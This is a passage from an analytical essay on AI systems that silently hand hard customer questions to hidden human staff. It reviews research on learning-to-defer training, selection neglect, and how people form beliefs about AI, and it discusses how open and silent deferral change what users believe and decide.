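In the loss L, the classifier's errors count only when r is 0, so its predictions on handed-off cases don't affect L. Training can therefore lower L by making the classifier better at the cases it keeps, even if that makes it worse at the others.

Suppose the phone company trains its AI and its deferral rule together. The AI's accuracy on the 70 easy questions rises from 95 to 97 percent, and its accuracy on the 30 hard ones falls from 50 to 20 percent. Employees still answer all the hard questions and get 27 right. Wrong answers fall from 6.5 to 5.1 per 100, so the new system is better by the field's standard. Customers see the chatbot's record improve from 93.5 to 94.9 percent. But the AI would now get 73.9 percent right if it answered every question itself, down from 81.5. The record customers see now overstates the AI's accuracy by 21 points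 instead of 12, although the company hands off the same questions.

Mozannar and Sontag control this trade-off with a weight in their loss function, which sets how much examples that the expert gets right count in the model's training. In one test on artificial data with two groups of cases, the expert was good at one group and the model was too simple to fit both. Setting the weight to zero, which removed the examples the expert got right from the model's training, gave the best results. The model and expert together were 6.39 percentage points more accurate than with the rival confidence method. Mozannar and Sontag expect such gains to be largest when data or the model's capacity is limited, so a large language model may have less to gain from specialising.

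Other researchers regard the specialisation as a weakness. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, note that models in this literature tend to excel only on cases where they are confident. Alves and colleagues argue that joint training is unsuitable for real services because, if experts become unavailable, the model has to answer the cases on which it is weakest by design. They train the classifier separately, on all cases, which removes the incentive to neglect the hard ones. But separate training does not remove the inflation in users' estimates of the AI that comes from selection alone. In the original phone example, customers overrated the AI by 12 points even though nobody had trained it to be bad at bills.

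L also has no term for what users know. If the company put an employee's name on every reply that an employee wrote, the errors and staff costs in the formula would stay the same. Silent and announced handoff therefore get the same score, and the objective gives developers no reason to prefer either.

A property that the loss omits can also get worse while accuracy holds up. In a study of hate speech and offensive language detection, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert. When they combined the two with the confidence method, the gap was 0.449, larger than for either alone. The system was not designed to discriminate, but its objective did not penalise discrimination. The loss also omits users' beliefs about an AI, so these can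 get worse in the same way.

### The case for optimising the pair

Defenders of the approach can point out that a customer with a doubled bill mainly needs the right explanation. Silent handoff cuts the phone company's wrong answers by almost two thirds compared with an AI that answers everything. In the CIFAR-10H test, the human-AI pair outperformed the average annotator even though people handled slightly less than half of the images. People can spend the time saved on easy cases on the hard ones, where a second look helps most.

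Deferring to people can help even when they are less accurate than the model overall. In one set of simulations in *Predict Responsibly*, the human decision-maker was less accurate than the model on average but had extra information and did well on one subgroup. The best deferring systems beat both the model alone and the decision-maker alone, because they sent the decision-maker more cases from that subgroup and fewer from the other.

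These are good arguments for handing questions to people, and they apply equally when customers are told about the handoff. The loss function doesn't depend on whether customers are told, so a company can tell them without giving up any of the accuracy these papers report, provided that customers don't respond by asking different questions or leaving. Experiments with real customers are needed to find out whether they do.

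### Quality that changes behind the same window

In the phone example so far, employees can take every question the gate sends them. Saketos and colleagues study what a system should do when employees cannot. In their model, a language model produces an answer and a confidence level for each question, and the system either releases the answer or puts the question in a queue for experts. The penalty is 1 for releasing a wrong answer, 0.25 for sending a question to an expert, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts have a 35 percent chance of finishing a question in each round.

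With these costs, the best policy never hands off a question that the model has more than about a 69 percent chance of getting right. As the queue grows, the confidence required to release the model's answer falls. When eight questions are waiting, the queue is full and the system releases every answer, however low the model's confidence. The same question can therefore go to an expert at ten o'clock and to the AI at eleven, even though the model and the company's settings haven't changed.

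Suppose the phone company receives 300 questions in a busy hour, 90 of them hard, and the employees can take only 30. The AI answers the other 60 hard questions and gets half of them right. Accuracy on hard questions falls from 90 to about 63 percent, and overall accuracy from 93.5 to 85.5 percent. The replies still arrive in the same window under the same name, so even a customer who has read a general notice that people sometimes help cannot tell that employees are answering only a third of the hard questions.

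People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning. If a service used a fixed rule to hand cases to experts like these, its quality would fall by noon. A rule that tracks these changes would limit the decline by giving more cases to the AI. This helps users that day but makes the chatbot's record harder to interpret. A customer who tests the chat with several bills in the morning may be judging employees' answers, and may then rely on the AI's answers to the same kind of question in the afternoon.

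### What a service would have to log

The company can see all of this if it records the right figures, broken down by kind of question and time of day:

- coverage
- accuracy by who answered, with a separate category for AI drafts that an employee approved unchanged
- the AI's accuracy on a random sample of the questions it handed off

The next table applies these figures to the phone company in a quiet hour, in the busy hour, and in a quiet hour after joint training.

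| | Quiet hour | Busy hour | After joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the AI's own answers | 95% | 85% | 97% |
| Accuracy of employees' answers | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| AI's accuracy on handed-off questions | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy that customers see | 93.5% | 85.5% | 94.9% |
| AI's accuracy if it answered everything | 81.5% | 81.5% | 73.9% |

In the busy hour, the problem is visible in the coverage figure. But after joint training, the only figures that get worse are the AI's accuracy on handed-off questions and the total that depends on it. A company can't detect this decline unless it records what the AI would have answered.

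*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that analysts can work out how deferral changed accuracy, case by case and on average, if the logs hold both the model's and the human's answer to each handed-off case. If the logs hold only the human's answers, analysts have to compare cases just on either side of the cut-off, which gives the effect of deferral for borderline cases only. For the phone company, that comparison would leave out the bills that the AI finds hardest.

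The answers that the AI gives on its own need a separate check. In the system that Saketos and colleagues study, an expert's review reveals whether the model was right, but only for questions that reach an expert. If the model gets lucky on the first few questions at some confidence level, the system may stop handing off questions at that level and never discover that the model is unreliable there. Their algorithm guards against this by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy at any level for which it has little evidence. A company can also have employees check a random sample of the answers that the AI sent on its own.

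The model's confidence cannot replace such checks. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Saketos and colleagues had a small language model answer each question twenty times. When all twenty answers agreed, the model was still wrong 21 percent of the time.

Checking a sample of 100 of the AI's unused answers is enough to estimate its accuracy on handed-off questions to within about 10 percentage points, and checking 400 narrows that to about 5. The checker has to compare each answer with the correct one rather than with the employee's reply, which may be wrong.

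Mou and colleagues warn that logs of an employee's accuracy over time could become a tool for monitoring individual workers, and they want the logs used only for deferral decisions. The figures listed above do not require names, because the company can pool all its employees' answers and still calculate how accurate the AI is on its own.

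## Experiments on how people judge an AI from the answers they see

Customers can't read the phone company's logs, so they judge the AI from the selected answers in the chat window. Experimenters have studied whether people correct for biased samples, and how they use what they have seen an AI do to predict how it will handle questions they haven't asked. The experiments in this section did not include hidden employees, so applying their results to silent handoff is an inference.

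### Whether people correct for missing cases

Selection neglect means treating the cases one sees as if they were a random sample of all cases. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested for it with participants who knew exactly how the selection worked. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn earned money for estimating the average of the six. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the side they had picked, adding numbers from the other side only when needed to show at least three.

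In one task, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the best estimate was 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. Participants estimated 119 on average. A control group that saw the same four numbers, plus a 70 in place of each missing one, estimated 110 on average.

Enke scored each estimate on a scale where 0 is the best estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers alone. The mean score was about 0.5, but people differed widely. Of the 224 participants in the main version and two variants, 51 (23 percent) ignored the missing numbers completely, and 74 were close to the correct rule. The other 99 fitted neither description, and many of them were inconsistent from one task to the next.

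These participants had passed a quiz on how the selection worked, and almost 80 percent of those who had to work out the average of the numbers above or below 100 got it right. Enke concludes that for many people the missing numbers didn't come to mind. Several variants of the experiment support this. When the computer hid numbers at random, which left no bias to correct, many participants still ignored them. A line on the screen reminding people to pay attention to the numbers they could not see lowered the mean score from 0.5 to 0.3. Six practice tasks in which participants learned the true average afterwards made no difference, apparently because people who find out that their estimates were wrong don't work out why.

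*Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, by López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), varied how much people knew about how the evidence they saw was selected. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, with 10, 40 or 60 red balls equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and put them back. It showed every red ball it drew but only one in ten of the blue ones. Participants then guessed how many balls in the urn were red, and won 10 euros if their guess in a randomly chosen round was right. Of three groups of 62, one knew the exact rule, one knew only that they would see some of the five draws, and one did not know that any draws were hidden.

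| | Knew the rule | Knew only that some draws were hidden | Did not know of hidden draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses of 60 red balls | 31.3% | 53.1% | 56.6% |
| Average guess, all rounds | 38.2 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Average guess, last round | 36.6 | 51.0 | 49.8 |
| Participants who won the prize | 54.8% | 46.8% | 38.7% |

With accurate guessing, about a third of guesses would be 60 and the average would be about 37. People who knew the rule came close to this. The other two groups, including people who had taken university statistics courses, guessed as if the visible balls were a random sample, and their error grew as they saw more balls. They had good reason to be suspicious, because everyone knew that no urn held more than 60 red balls, and in an urn with 40, about 87 percent of the visible balls would be red. Yet their confidence rose from round to round, and they were as sure of their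 guesses as the people who knew the rule.

The two studies' results seem to conflict, because everyone in Bonn knew the rule and many neglected it anyway. López-Pérez and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how hard the problems were. Their informed participants only had to count, since any of the five draws they couldn't see was blue. In Bonn, people had to give each missing number a value and recompute an average. Enke also ran an easier version in which every number was either 70 or 130, and the mean score there fell to 0.13.

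A reminder helped participants in the Bonn experiment, but knowing that some draws were hidden hardly helped those in the urn experiment. This is probably because the Bonn participants already knew which numbers were missing and only had to think of them. To correct for selection, people seem to need both to know the rule and to have it in mind, so notices that state the rule would probably work better than notices that only mention human help.

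A customer of a chatbot that openly abstains is roughly in the position of the middle group in the urn experiment. The customer can see that some questions went unanswered but doesn't know how the software picked them or how the AI would have done on them. In the phone example, a customer who completely ignored the unanswered questions would estimate the AI's accuracy at 95 percent, when its accuracy on all questions is 81.5 percent. A customer with the average score from Bonn would estimate about 88 percent. Real customers may overestimate by more, because the Bonn participants knew what the missing cases were worth.

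Silent handoff makes the correction even harder because the customer sees no gap, so a reminder to think about missing answers would not help. The customer would have to suspect that a human wrote some of the answers. Even the least informed participants in the urn experiment saw the number of balls on their screens change from round to round, a kind of clue that this customer doesn't get.

### Assuming that an AI finds hard what people find hard

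Users need to estimate an AI's overall accuracy and also predict how it will do on a particular new question. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make such predictions through human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for an AI.

Their model has two parts. People think of an AI as having a single level of ability in a subject, and they expect its chance of success to rise with that ability and fall with the difficulty of the task. They also judge difficulty partly by human standards:

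perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). With any projection, a success on a task that people find hard is strong evidence of ability, because an AI of low ability would rarely manage it. A failure on a task that people find easy is strong evidence of low ability. For a human student both inferences are reasonable. They are unreliable for an AI whose errors follow a different pattern.

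Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each as the share of online participants who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) solved 82 percent of the problems and did about as well on those people found hard as on those they found easy. The researchers had 222 participants predict the answers of a randomly chosen person and 911 predict ChatGPT's. For each extra percentage point of human difficulty, the forecasts fell by 0.67 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. People expected ChatGPT to solve around 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest, so they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones.

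In the next stage, participants forecast ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and revised their forecast. A success raised the forecast more if people found the solved problem hard. The estimated rise was about 13 percentage points larger after success on a typical hard problem than on a typical easy one. The pattern was weaker for failures, which lowered forecasts about 5 points less when the problem was hard than when it was easy. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that, besides projection, success on a hard problem may have counted for more partly because the problem being forecast was also hard, which made the two problems alike.

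Projection can persist despite a good deal of experience. In another experiment, participants assigned each of 60 problems to either an AI or a randomly chosen person, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the grade-school problems and 23 percent of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the high-school problems. At the end, participants chose who would solve a further batch of each type.

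For 59 of these participants, the AI was called "Morgan", had a humanlike logo, and displayed its sample answers as if typing them. For 58 others, it was a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34 percent chose the AI for everything, compared with 15 percent in the black-box group. Only 55 percent of the Morgan group chose the best policy, compared with 73 percent of the black-box group. The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers controlled for these expectations.

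These groups are small. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less over-adoption of the black box, but the share choosing the best policy did not rise. The finding on over-adoption is therefore firmer than the finding on policy choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in the earlier sample misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the problems by school level for the later sample.

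They also tested projection on Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install the seat, or recommend a baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the car-seat mistake. The researchers showed understandable mistakes to 451 current or expecting parents and strange but equally useless ones to another 454. Trust fell 75 percent further after the strange mistakes. Afterwards, 39 percent of the parents who saw strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of those who saw understandable ones.

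### What silent handoff adds to the record

Projection matters here because customers see different successes and failures under different arrangements. In the phone example, if the gate sorts perfectly, the chat's record over 100 questions looks like this:

| Answers under the AI's name | AI answers everything | Open abstention | Silent handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, right | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
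| Easy questions, wrong | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hard questions, right | 15 | 0 | 27 |
| Hard questions, wrong | 15 | 0 | 3 |

In the experiment with ChatGPT, easy successes raised beliefs least and hard successes raised them most. With selective answering alone, the customer sees only easy successes, while silent handoff adds 27 hard ones. If customers reason as Dreyfuss and Raux describe, the silent record should impress them more than the record with open abstention, even though its accuracy is slightly lower (93.5 against 95 percent). It could also raise their opinion of the AI on questions that employees never touched. This is an inference, and none of the experiments tested it with hidden human answers.

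The inference assumes that the questions an AI hands off are hard for people. Explaining a doubled bill is probably hard, since it takes an employee some work. Other handed-off questions may be trivial for a person, such as a badly worded request that the software fails to parse. An employee who silently answers such a request adds an easy success, which barely improves the customer's opinion of the AI, but also prevents the kind of strange misunderstanding that greatly reduced people's trust in Dewey. Whether the question is hard or easy for people, the customer ends up with a higher opinion of the AI than its own answers would have produced.

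Silent handoff may also increase projection. An assistant whose answers partly come from people is likely to seem more humanlike, especially if it has a human name, as Lisa did. In the experiment with Morgan, over-adoption was higher when the AI was presented as humanlike. Participants in that experiment had seen the AI fail on about a third of the grade-school problems they gave it, yet a third of the participants still chose it for everything. The phone company's customers never see most of the failures that might make them more selective.

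### How far a belief spreads

If a good answer only affects beliefs about very similar questions, hidden human help with billing questions won't change what a customer expects on other subjects. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing one answer changes beliefs about other questions. They define the human generalization function as what a person believes about an AI's chance of answering one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different one, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI benchmarks, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles.

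For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that were more likely to produce a change, and used it to choose most of the later pairs. The full collection of 18,972 judgments over-represents such pairs, so it can't show how often people change their estimates in general.

This is evidence against a strong version of the inference about silent handoff. Seeing the chatbot explain a bill well may not change a customer's opinion of how it handles roaming charges, let alone tax law. It is weaker evidence against the central concern, that the customer will overrate the AI on bills, because the customer only has to generalize from one bill to another. Vafa and colleagues also tested one answer at a time, and a customer who sees 27 good answers has more evidence to judge from.

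People were more likely to change their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one. The small model predicted an average probability of change of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one, which mirrors the pattern in the survey. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect beliefs about how the AI would do on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would. Silent handoff hides most of the AI's wrong answers, so it removes much of the evidence that people respond to most readily.

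People's generalisations can also be wrong. Some participants saw Llama 2, an open model from Meta, track the positions of players in a football puzzle and became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it then failed. Vafa and colleagues used their predictions of people's beliefs to calculate how well the actual answers of eight models matched what people would expect. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user willing to rely on an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, but worst for a user who required 99 percent, which suggests that its good answers made people too confident. However, the eight models all scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99 percent level, so the ranking there depends on small differences.

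In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found beliefs that spread more widely. They had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either an AI or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores. The researchers chose AI partners that were about as accurate as the human ones on each topic, so differences between the estimates for AI and human partners reflect what people believe about AI.

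Workers who received no scores expected an AI partner to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did themselves, compared with 0.8 more for a human partner. Workers who received scores adjusted their expectations quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues studied how workers' beliefs about an AI's abilities on different topics were related. They used item response theory, a statistical method used in many school tests to infer abilities from right and wrong answers. A model with a separate ability for each topic fitted the workers' estimates better than a model with one general ability, so people did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities on different topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's.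 Even after four rounds of scores, their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the AI's overall average.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to, because the trivia players repeatedly saw scores for whole sets of questions on four topics, while participants in the benchmark survey saw single answers from a far wider range of topics. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people extend their beliefs about an AI from one subject to another when they think the two require related abilities, as with mathematics and physics. A phone company's customers would probably do this to some extent across questions about contracts, roaming and bills, though these studies didn't test such questions.

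The trivia experiment suggests that silent handoff also makes it harder for people to learn that an AI is strong on one topic and weak on another. They already find this difficult, and silent handoff removes most of the contrast they could learn from. In the phone example, it shrinks the visible gap in accuracy between easy and hard questions from 45 points to 5.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, a 2026 study, finds that what people conclude about an AI in one task becomes their starting point in the next. Each participant completes three tasks in random order, including finding grammatical errors and answering questions about images, and the researchers set the AI's accuracy at a different level for each. Researchers could use the same design to study silent handoff, with humans secretly providing answers in one task and the AI working alone in another.

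### Whether beliefs change what people do

A customer can think better of an AI without using it any differently. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance by how much people bid to use an AI tool. First, 577 American adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to longer ones with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and people who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth.

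More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The one-error and five-error conditions happen to match the AI's visible and actual error rates on hard questions in the phone example, 10 and 50 percent. Bids were 6 cents higher after one error than after five, or a little under 30 percent, which gives a rough idea of how much difference it makes to hide that many errors.

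Participants' bids changed less than the errors justified. People who expected the tool to keep its success rate and cared only about average winnings would have bid about 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. But participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and doubts about their own skill may have kept the bids low regardless of what they thought of the tool.

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more than failures on complex ones, as human projection implies. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant. In their questionnaire, however, failures on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than failures on complex ones did. They also cite a 2022 study by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people judged a model less accurate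 when its mistakes were on tasks described as easy. The difficulty of the tasks an AI fails may therefore affect people's beliefs about it even if it doesn't affect their bids.

The result on bids may also be weaker evidence about projection than it first appears. Everyone watched the same ten diagrams, so a person who saw failures on the simple ones also saw successes on the complex ones. If people project human difficulty onto the AI, failures on simple diagrams should lower their beliefs about it more than failures on complex ones would, and successes on complex diagrams should raise them more than successes on simple ones would. These two effects cancel exactly in the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory, because estimated ability depends only on the number of correct answers when everyone attempts the same tasks. Someone who projected human difficulty completely and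 reasoned this way would bid the same in both conditions.

This cancellation does not occur under silent handoff, because the customer sees successes on hard questions without extra failures on easy ones. A closer test would compare the bids of a group shown only easy successes with those of a group shown both easy and hard ones. Current evidence better supports an effect of hidden errors on people's behavior than any additional effect of question difficulty.

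### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

A company could try to correct customers' beliefs by publishing how often its AI is right on its own. According to a summary in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues found that a model's stated accuracy had a significant effect on people's trust, but that the effect shrank quickly once they had watched the model in use.

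If that holds for chatbots, silent handoff would make users doubt an honest accuracy figure. Suppose the phone company states that its AI alone is right 81.5 percent of the time. A customer who checks the answers will find 93.5 percent of them right, and may well decide that the published number is out of date or too modest. How soon this happens depends on how often the customer uses the service. The trivia players needed about 50 to 70 questions before their estimates settled, and many customers won't ask a phone company that many in years. For occasional users, a published figure could remain the main thing they know about the AI.

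Examples of an AI's mistakes can teach people more than a single percentage can. Mozannar and colleagues chose a small set of questions to show where an AI was strong and weak at answering questions about written passages. Online workers tried each question, saw whether they and the AI had been right, and wrote down a lesson about when to trust it. Even with these carefully chosen examples, only about half of the workers correctly worked out where the AI made its errors. Those who did then performed better on new questions. Customers under silent handoff have a much harder task, because employees replace most of the AI's mistakes before customers can learn from them.

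### Older models and more experienced users

Several of these results come from older AI systems. Participants forecast how well an August 2023 version of ChatGPT would do at mathematics, the trivia experiment used even weaker models in January 2023, and the most capable model in the benchmark survey was GPT-4. Current models would solve nearly all the school problems that ChatGPT 3.5 attempted, so the measured gap between people's forecasts and its performance no longer applies. The experiments on selection neglect used numbers and coloured balls, so newer AI does not make their results outdated.

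Whether people still assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI depends more on the people than on the model, and it could change as they gain experience. In the 2026 diagram experiment, where the researchers scripted the errors, five failures on simple diagrams lowered bids more than five failures on complex ones, but only among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. This is only a hint, because Anthis and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, and it concerns exposure to material about AI rather than experience using it. If the pattern is real, successes on hard tasks will impress customers less as they become more familiar with AI. They would still credit the chatbot with the employees' answers, because knowing a lot about AI doesn't help them tell who typed a particular reply.

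## Experiments on AI that openly declines to answer

Openly declining to answer keeps users from crediting the AI with an employee's work, but it can also affect what they decide. In three experiments, being told that an AI was declining to answer changed the decisions people then made themselves, not always for the better.

### Financial advice with gaps

Wolczynski and colleagues asked 455 American adults to make eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing retirement savings. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants made a choice, read a message from an AI adviser, and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

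For 242 participants, the adviser abstained on two decisions, which a computer picked at random from the middle four, and showed only the words "No advice available." The other 213 received advice every time. In the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, whichever group they were in, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it. All the advice was sound, so better advice cannot explain any difference between the groups.

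Participants had rated their own financial skill beforehand, and the researchers classed the top 30 percent (115 people) as experts. Participants' responses to abstention depended on how skilled they believed they were, and their actual accuracy on earlier decisions did not predict those responses.

| | Experts, always advised | Experts, AI sometimes abstained | Others, always advised | Others, AI sometimes abstained |
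|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice, last two decisions | 38.2% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden of using the AI (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Confidence in the AI's advice, last two decisions (0 to 100) | 77.7 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Final answer right, middle four decisions | 85% | 82% | 93% | 84% |
| Final answer right, last two decisions | 78% | 87% | 90% | 85% |

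The two groups' responses differed significantly (p = 0.016), but the drop among non-experts was not statistically significant on its own. In the main model, that drop was −0.264 in log-odds (standard error 0.228, p of about 0.25). In percentage points, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 to a rise of about 3.5. The fall was significant in one supplementary analysis, of 228 people who had made an early mistake. Abstention may therefore make less confident users somewhat less receptive to advice, but the experiment does not establish this.

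Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to cognitive burden, the effort of weighing each piece of advice against one's own judgment. This effort is greatest for people who already have a firm opinion, and each abstention spares them one comparison. People who doubt their own judgment get no such relief, because they still face a hard decision and have less help. The burden scores in the table and the timing of the change both fit this account. Before any abstention, experts whose own first answer was wrong accepted the advice 57 percent of the time in the always-advised group and 61 percent in the group that saw abstentions. Afterwards, the rates were 41 and 67 percent, which suggests that abstention mainly kept experts from tiring of the advice.

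However, the researchers estimate that lower burden raised experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of 15. They also measured burden after the decisions, so they cannot show that lower burden came before higher acceptance. Another possible cause is irritation at the AI's disagreement. Where the AI would have abstained, it advised the always-advised group to switch to the other good option. It therefore disagreed with them about three times in the first six decisions, compared with once in the abstention group. Experts who met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, but that group had only 55 experts.

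Experts in the abstention group also followed the AI more often, but this greater reliance didn't come with greater trust. Neither they nor the group's other participants reported more confidence in the AI's advice than the always-advised group did, even though the abstention group's instructions described it as "high-confidence, high-value input".

Withholding sound advice during the middle four decisions lowered non-experts' final accuracy on those decisions to 84 percent, compared with 93 percent for those who always got advice.

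### Clinicians who read "the model defers to you"

An AI that selectively declines to answer should withhold mostly bad advice, and Jabbour and colleagues tested one that came close to this ideal. The clinicians in their study treated patients whose respiratory failure could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, or any combination of these. The AI scored the likelihood of each condition separately, so it could defer on one and still predict the others.

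Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with the AI. The AI showed 125 clinicians every prediction. For the other 134, it deferred on the predictions most likely to mislead, which the researchers had identified from the patients' true diagnoses. Only about 10 percent of these predictions were right. The figures below cover only treatment decisions for the conditions in these predictions.

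| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 259 clinicians** | | | |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| **181 clinicians new to AI** | | | |
| Correct decisions | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 38% | 51% | 42% |
| Missed treatments | 30% | 43% | 43% |
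| **78 clinicians with AI experience** | | | |
| Correct decisions | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 44% | 58% | 35% |
| Missed treatments | 35% | 37–38% | 37% |

Showing clinicians the wrong predictions cut their accuracy from 62 to 50 percent. Withholding those predictions raised it to 55 percent, which is not significantly below the unaided 62 percent, although the uncertainty is wide (40 to 69 percent). Unnecessary treatments returned to their unaided level, but missed treatments remained significantly higher, at 42 percent compared with 31 percent unaided. For patients who had the condition, the wrong prediction was nearly always that it was unlikely. Clinicians who read "the model defers to you" therefore missed about as many needed treatments as clinicians who read a false "unlikely". Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating these patients may do more harm than overtreating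 them.

They suggest that clinicians took the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone had confirmed that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions. Under either explanation, clinicians should also have given fewer unnecessary treatments than they did alone, but the rate was 41 percent, compared with 40 percent alone. The order of the cases may also have contributed, since everyone did the unaided cases first.

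The rise in missed treatments came mainly from clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice. They missed 30 percent of treatments alone and 43 percent with deferral, while the rate among clinicians who had used such tools went from 35 to 37 percent. Experience with the tools may teach people what a deferral means, but the researchers did not test the difference between the groups for significance. The clinicians with this experience were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians.

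### How the wording of a deferral message changes accuracy

A deferral notice had a better effect in a study by Bondi and colleagues, which asked 198 people to judge whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs, 20 with each of four kinds of message. The AI had deferred on all 80, though participants did not know this. In the table, "about" marks figures calculated from published averages.

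| Message with the photograph | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, plus its prediction | about 59% |

A short message saying that the AI had deferred raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues think that people took the message to mean the photograph was difficult, so they concentrated harder. This is a guess, because the study did not record how long people spent on each photograph. The clinicians provide some indirect support, because they rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without AI).

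Adding the AI's prediction lowered people's accuracy, even though the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on half of them. Correct predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while wrong ones lowered it by 8.7. The same photographs tended to be difficult for both people and the AI. When the AI was right, most people would have given the same answer without it, so its prediction could add little. When it was wrong, people were already close to guessing and were easier to mislead.

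This matters for companies whose employees see an AI's draft before they reply. If the software sends employees the questions the AI is worst at answering, along with its suggested answers, those suggestions may do more harm than good. But Bondi and colleagues do not expect their exact pattern to hold for other tasks. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better with the deferral notice, but the prediction affected them somewhat differently.

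### What people take a silence to mean

People answered differently after reading these messages, even though none of the messages included the right answer. People interpret an AI's statement that it won't answer as information. The photograph labellers probably took it as a warning of difficulty, while some clinicians may have taken it as a weak "no". Tests of deferral systems that reuse answers from people who worked without AI miss this effect, so their estimates of the combined system's accuracy can be wrong.

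The clinicians' and labellers' results are compatible because the two studies made different comparisons. Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians' work when the AI deferred with their work before they had heard of the AI, while Bondi and colleagues compared different messages among people who all knew that an AI was involved. The clinicians also saw the AI's predictions for other conditions when it deferred on one, whereas the labellers had only one question to answer about each photograph.

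A chatbot that declines to answer without giving a reason could leave users to guess why. Suppose a phone company's customer asks whether a doubled bill contains a mistake, and the chatbot replies that it has no answer. The customer might conclude that the chatbot found nothing wrong and pay, or that the case is unusual and call the company. Giving the reason, such as that the chatbot cannot see individual charges, would make the customer less likely to assume that the bill is correct.

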